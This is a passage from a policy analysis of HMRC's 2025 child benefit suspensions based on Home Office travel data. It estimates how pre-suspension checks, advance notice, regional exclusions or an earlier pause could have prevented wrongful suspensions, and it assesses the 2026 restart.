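On October 29, 2025, HMRC decided to bring back the check, and by November 14 it had applied it to every case it had opened, according to the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. HMRC trained the temporary staff to use a simpler version and automatically restored payments to people who still had a job in the UK.

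The simpler check cleared 5,327 people, about 38% of those wrongly suspended. If HMRC had used it before suspending anyone, none of these people would have lost a payment. The number is somewhat uncertain because, as Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit*, HMRC could not fully separate people cleared through PAYE from those who had sent in evidence. The simpler check was also less thorough than the pilot's and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. At the pilot's rate of 13%, it would have cleared about 3,000 people.

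Even so, moving the check saved HMRC very little. Its staff had to run the check on every case anyway, and between August and February they also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. If HMRC had taught the simple version to its temporary staff in July, the rollout might have started a couple of weeks later.

The check's main weakness is that it can't clear people who have no employer. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, people who are self-employed or on benefits make up most cases. The check can also wrongly clear someone who has moved abroad but is still on a British payroll.

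### The price of asking first

HMRC could also have written to people and waited a month before suspending anyone. This could have spared every eligible family that replied in time, whether or not a parent had an employer. The drawback is that HMRC would have paid the ineligible claimants for another month. The National Audit Office does not put a price on that month, but a rough estimate is possible. If every ineligible family had one child, the extra payments would have come to

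9,010 × £27.05 a week × 4.3 weeks ≈ £1.0 million

Families on child benefit have 1.7 children on average, which raises the weekly payment to about £39.50 and the total to £1.5 million. Either total is small next to the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved through the rollout. That saving is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or three years of payments to an average family. Most of it comes from stopping payments that would otherwise have continued for years, so stopping them a month later makes little difference.

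The true cost could be lower, because HMRC can try to recover overpayments, although recovery may be hard when the family lives abroad. It could be higher if some of the people who confirmed their eligibility by phone had left the UK.

The month would have cost about £108 per wrongful suspension prevented if all 14,156 eligible people had replied in time, and about £216 if only half had. The longer notice period at the invented benefit agency cost far more because it delayed eight correct suspensions, at $400 each, for every wrongful one it prevented. HMRC would have delayed only 0.64, at about £170 each, if everyone had replied. Asking first is therefore cheapest when the payments are small and most of the flags are wrong.

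Suspending payments first also withholds money from families who are entitled to it. For each month that all 14,156 wrongful suspensions lasted, HMRC withheld about £2.4 million from these families to avoid paying £1.5 million to families who weren't entitled to it. HMRC later repaid the withheld money, whereas it could not always expect to recover overpayments from people who had emigrated. But the families had to manage without the money in the meantime, and some described the sudden loss of income and the demands for proof as distressing.

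Giving a month's notice would hardly have changed the result of HMRC's own value-for-money test. HMRC expected this scheme and some smaller ones to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 13.9 to 1. The travel checks were meant to find about 75,000 ineligible claims in that time. A month's notice for each would have reduced the savings by about £13 million and the return to about 13.4 to 1, well above the minimum of 3 to 1 that the government usually expects.

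### Using both safeguards

The PAYE check and the letter partly protect the same people. Suppose that 80% of eligible people reply within the month, whether or not they have an employer:

| Safeguards before suspension | Wrongful suspensions | Eligible families who have to prove something |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,156 | 14,156 |
| PAYE check | 8,829 | 8,829 |
| A month's notice | 2,831 | 14,156 |
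| Both | 1,766 | 8,829 |

On its own, the PAYE check prevents 5,327 wrongful suspensions. If HMRC already asks families by letter before suspending payments, adding the check prevents only 1,065 more. It is still worth having because it also spares 5,327 families the letter and protects employed people who wouldn't open it.

A clearer letter would raise the 80%. HMRC's communications specialists and outside groups helped redesign it for the restart. HMRC now sends everyone a short form with 15 questions, and sends the long one only to people whose answers suggest that the withdrawal agreement may apply. It has dropped the letters from schools and doctors, so it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. An adviser quoted by The Detail also suggested asking people whether they had travelled at all, since some had cancelled their trips, in one case after a child had a seizure at the departure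 gate.

### Out by air and home by land

Many people in Northern Ireland use Dublin airport, which is across a land border where nobody checks passports. A Belfast mother whom The Detail calls Maria flew from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had the airline's record of her departure but no record of her return. HMRC stopped her child benefit and asked for bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records.

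HMRC suspended payments to 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) turned out to be eligible. In the rest of the UK, the share was about 60%. The gaps in the Home Office's data on travel between the UK and Ireland were documented, so HMRC could have predicted the problem.

The pilot's results probably showed the problem in Northern Ireland, but someone had to break them down by region to see it. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if 90% were eligible, HMRC would have found about 126 eligible people, compared with 65 at the pilot's overall rate. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so 140 cases were enough.

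Excluding everyone in Northern Ireland from the checks would have prevented 744 wrongful suspensions but missed 82 ineligible claims, worth about £500,000 at HMRC's average saving. That is about £700 for each wrongful suspension prevented, several times the cost of asking claimants first. About 95% of the wrongful suspensions would still have happened.

HMRC excluded everyone in Northern Ireland when it restarted the checks in March 2026. From April it excluded only those who had travelled to Ireland, because the others were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK. If that was also true in the first rollout, at most about 210 of the 826 had gone somewhere other than Ireland. At a 39% ineligibility rate, 210 people would account for all 82 ineligible claims. The narrower exclusion therefore removes most of the wrong flags and loses few correct ones.

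It may not protect Maria, because she left on a direct flight to Italy. The Home Office has since added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to its airline data, but these don't cover a bus trip from Dublin to Belfast either. The PAYE check and the month to reply are the safeguards that matter for someone like her.

### Stopping the rollout sooner

HMRC suspended payments slowly at first, at 200 to 400 a week, and then sped up from the middle of September. It expected more calls as the number of cases grew, so a rise in calls alone did not look alarming. Calls as a share of open cases were a better signal, because growth by itself should not raise that share:

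| Week beginning | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| September 22 | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| October 6 | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| October 20 | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| October 27 | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |

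The share tripled in two weeks. If HMRC had paused on October 5 to find out why, it would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions, roughly 8,500 of them wrongful. The pause would also have delayed about 5,400 correct ones. This signal is easier to see in hindsight, since a small number of cases had already produced a share of 10% in August. But investigating a false alarm would have taken HMRC only a few days.

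The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, but new suspensions peaked during that time. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week of October 20. If the share of eligible people was the same as in the checks overall, about 3,100 of these enquiries concerned eligible people. A manager with the authority to stop new cases on the first day of doubt would have helped more than redesigning the process quickly.

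Repairing the damage afterwards may also have been expensive. After the PAYE check, 18,467 people from the rollout remained. In the pilot, 61% of the people left at this point were ineligible. The same rate in the rollout would mean about 11,300 ineligible people, but HMRC found only about 9,300. If the lenient phone calls explain the whole difference, HMRC let about 2,000 ineligible people keep their benefit and lost about £13 million in savings. Part of the difference probably has other causes, such as the five-year search, but even a quarter of the £13 million would be about twice the price of asking everyone first.

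### The options side by side

The estimates below overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Change | Wrongful suspensions prevented | Main cost | Time needed | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAYE check before suspension | 3,000 to 5,300 | Staff time; a few emigrants on British payrolls go unnoticed | About two weeks | HMRC |
| A month's notice | 7,100 if half of eligible people reply, 14,156 if all do | £1.0 to £1.5 million in extra payments | About two weeks | HMRC |
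| Leaving out Northern Ireland | 744 | 82 ineligible claims missed | Probably days | HMRC |
| Ferry and rail records | Unknown | Technical work | About six weeks | HMRC and the Home Office |
| A pause on October 5 | About 8,500 | About 5,400 correct suspensions delayed | A day | HMRC |

The two-week estimate for the month's notice is based on what HMRC did in October. Within about two weeks of recognising the problem, it opened some 370 enquiries without suspending anyone's payments, using a basic PAYE check and a shorter letter. It could have done the same in August without anyone else's permission.

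A month's notice is the best single change in the table. It may prevent the most wrongful suspensions, and HMRC could protect the people affected without first discovering the problem with Dublin airport, the cancelled trips or the returns by ferry. Better data would still let HMRC send fewer letters.

### The restart in 2026

HMRC resumed new enquiries in March 2026. It now checks PAYE first, then gives people a month to reply. It suspends the payment only if they don't reply, and waits another month before deciding whether to end the claim. It also leaves out cases where the child was born after the parent's absence, which the five-year search had made more common. Since April, people have been able to send their evidence online.

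At first HMRC limited new enquiries to 50 a week. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff called or texted claimants to ask whether they had understood the letter. At 50 a week, the original 23,794 cases would have taken nine years, so the cap made sense only as a test. But in seven weeks HMRC could collect about 350 cases, enough to eventually estimate the share of ineligible claims to within about five percentage points. HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April and had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by July 27, so the rate must have risen well above 100 at some point.

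Of the roughly 650 cases that HMRC had closed by then, almost half involved ineligible people, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Marks attributes the improvement to the PAYE check and better case selection. The PAYE check alone could explain it, because without the 5,327 people it cleared, about 51% of the settled cases in the first rollout would have involved ineligible people.

The share may still rise, because eligible people tend to answer quickly while the cases of people who don't reply stay open. In the first rollout, Marks's figures show the same 23,800 cases looking very different as time went on:

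| End of month | Cases closed | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

When Marks gave evidence in January, HMRC had confirmed only about 5% of the people as ineligible, and the committee's chair called this "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks correctly predicted that the final share would be between 30% and 50%. Judging a fix by the first closed cases can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

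The share of ineligible people also does not measure the harm that the new process is supposed to prevent. Measuring that harm requires the number of eligible people who lost a payment after the restart, which Marks's letter does not give. If HMRC asks 4,100 people and half are eligible, that number could be close to zero, or several hundred if many don't answer in time.

### HMRC's defence of the scheme

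HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million a year, or 2% of spending, and says that unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. Apart from travel data, it has few ways to find people who leave without telling anyone. It could regularly ask all 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility, but that would trouble far more people than the 23,794 whose payments it suspended, about 0.3% of the total. This is a good argument for using the travel data, but it doesn't justify stopping payments first, since HMRC could have asked the same 23,794 people to confirm their eligibility.

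Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible people to face a "small additional administrational burden". It points out that complaints about its child benefit checks have remained low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. These figures are a poor measure of the harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and most people who get their money back do not complain formally. HMRC handled nearly one phone call for every person whose payments it suspended, and it could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible people had waited for their payments to resume.

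Marks has apologised for the errors and accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations. The auditors criticise how HMRC managed the rollout, but they want it to keep trying new ways of finding fraud. They consider the £60 million saving significant, even though HMRC had hoped for £128 million in the first year.

### Will the changes last?

Staff removed the PAYE check in 2025 because they were short of experienced colleagues, and this could happen again. A group led by a director now oversees HMRC's child benefit checks. The government board that approves the data sharing did not know about the 2025 changes, because HMRC did not have to report them once the pilot was over. The board now asks organisations once a year whether they have changed their process. That may discourage careless changes, but HMRC suspended child benefit for all 23,794 people in about three months, so an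 annual question could easily come too late. A rule requiring staff to test the new process on a few hundred cases before they remove any pre-suspension check would give better protection.

The pressure to find more ineligible claims has also grown. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024, and HMRC is discussing with the Home Office how to make up some of the shortfall. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel records. HMRC promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before a claim began, or to investigate people twice for the same reason. A longer search could find parents who left years ago, whose claims have cost the most since, but it could also bring back cases like Pilbrow's holiday in Vienna. As long as HMRC checks PAYE and contacts parents before suspending payments, most families affected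 by a mistake of that kind should receive a letter at most.
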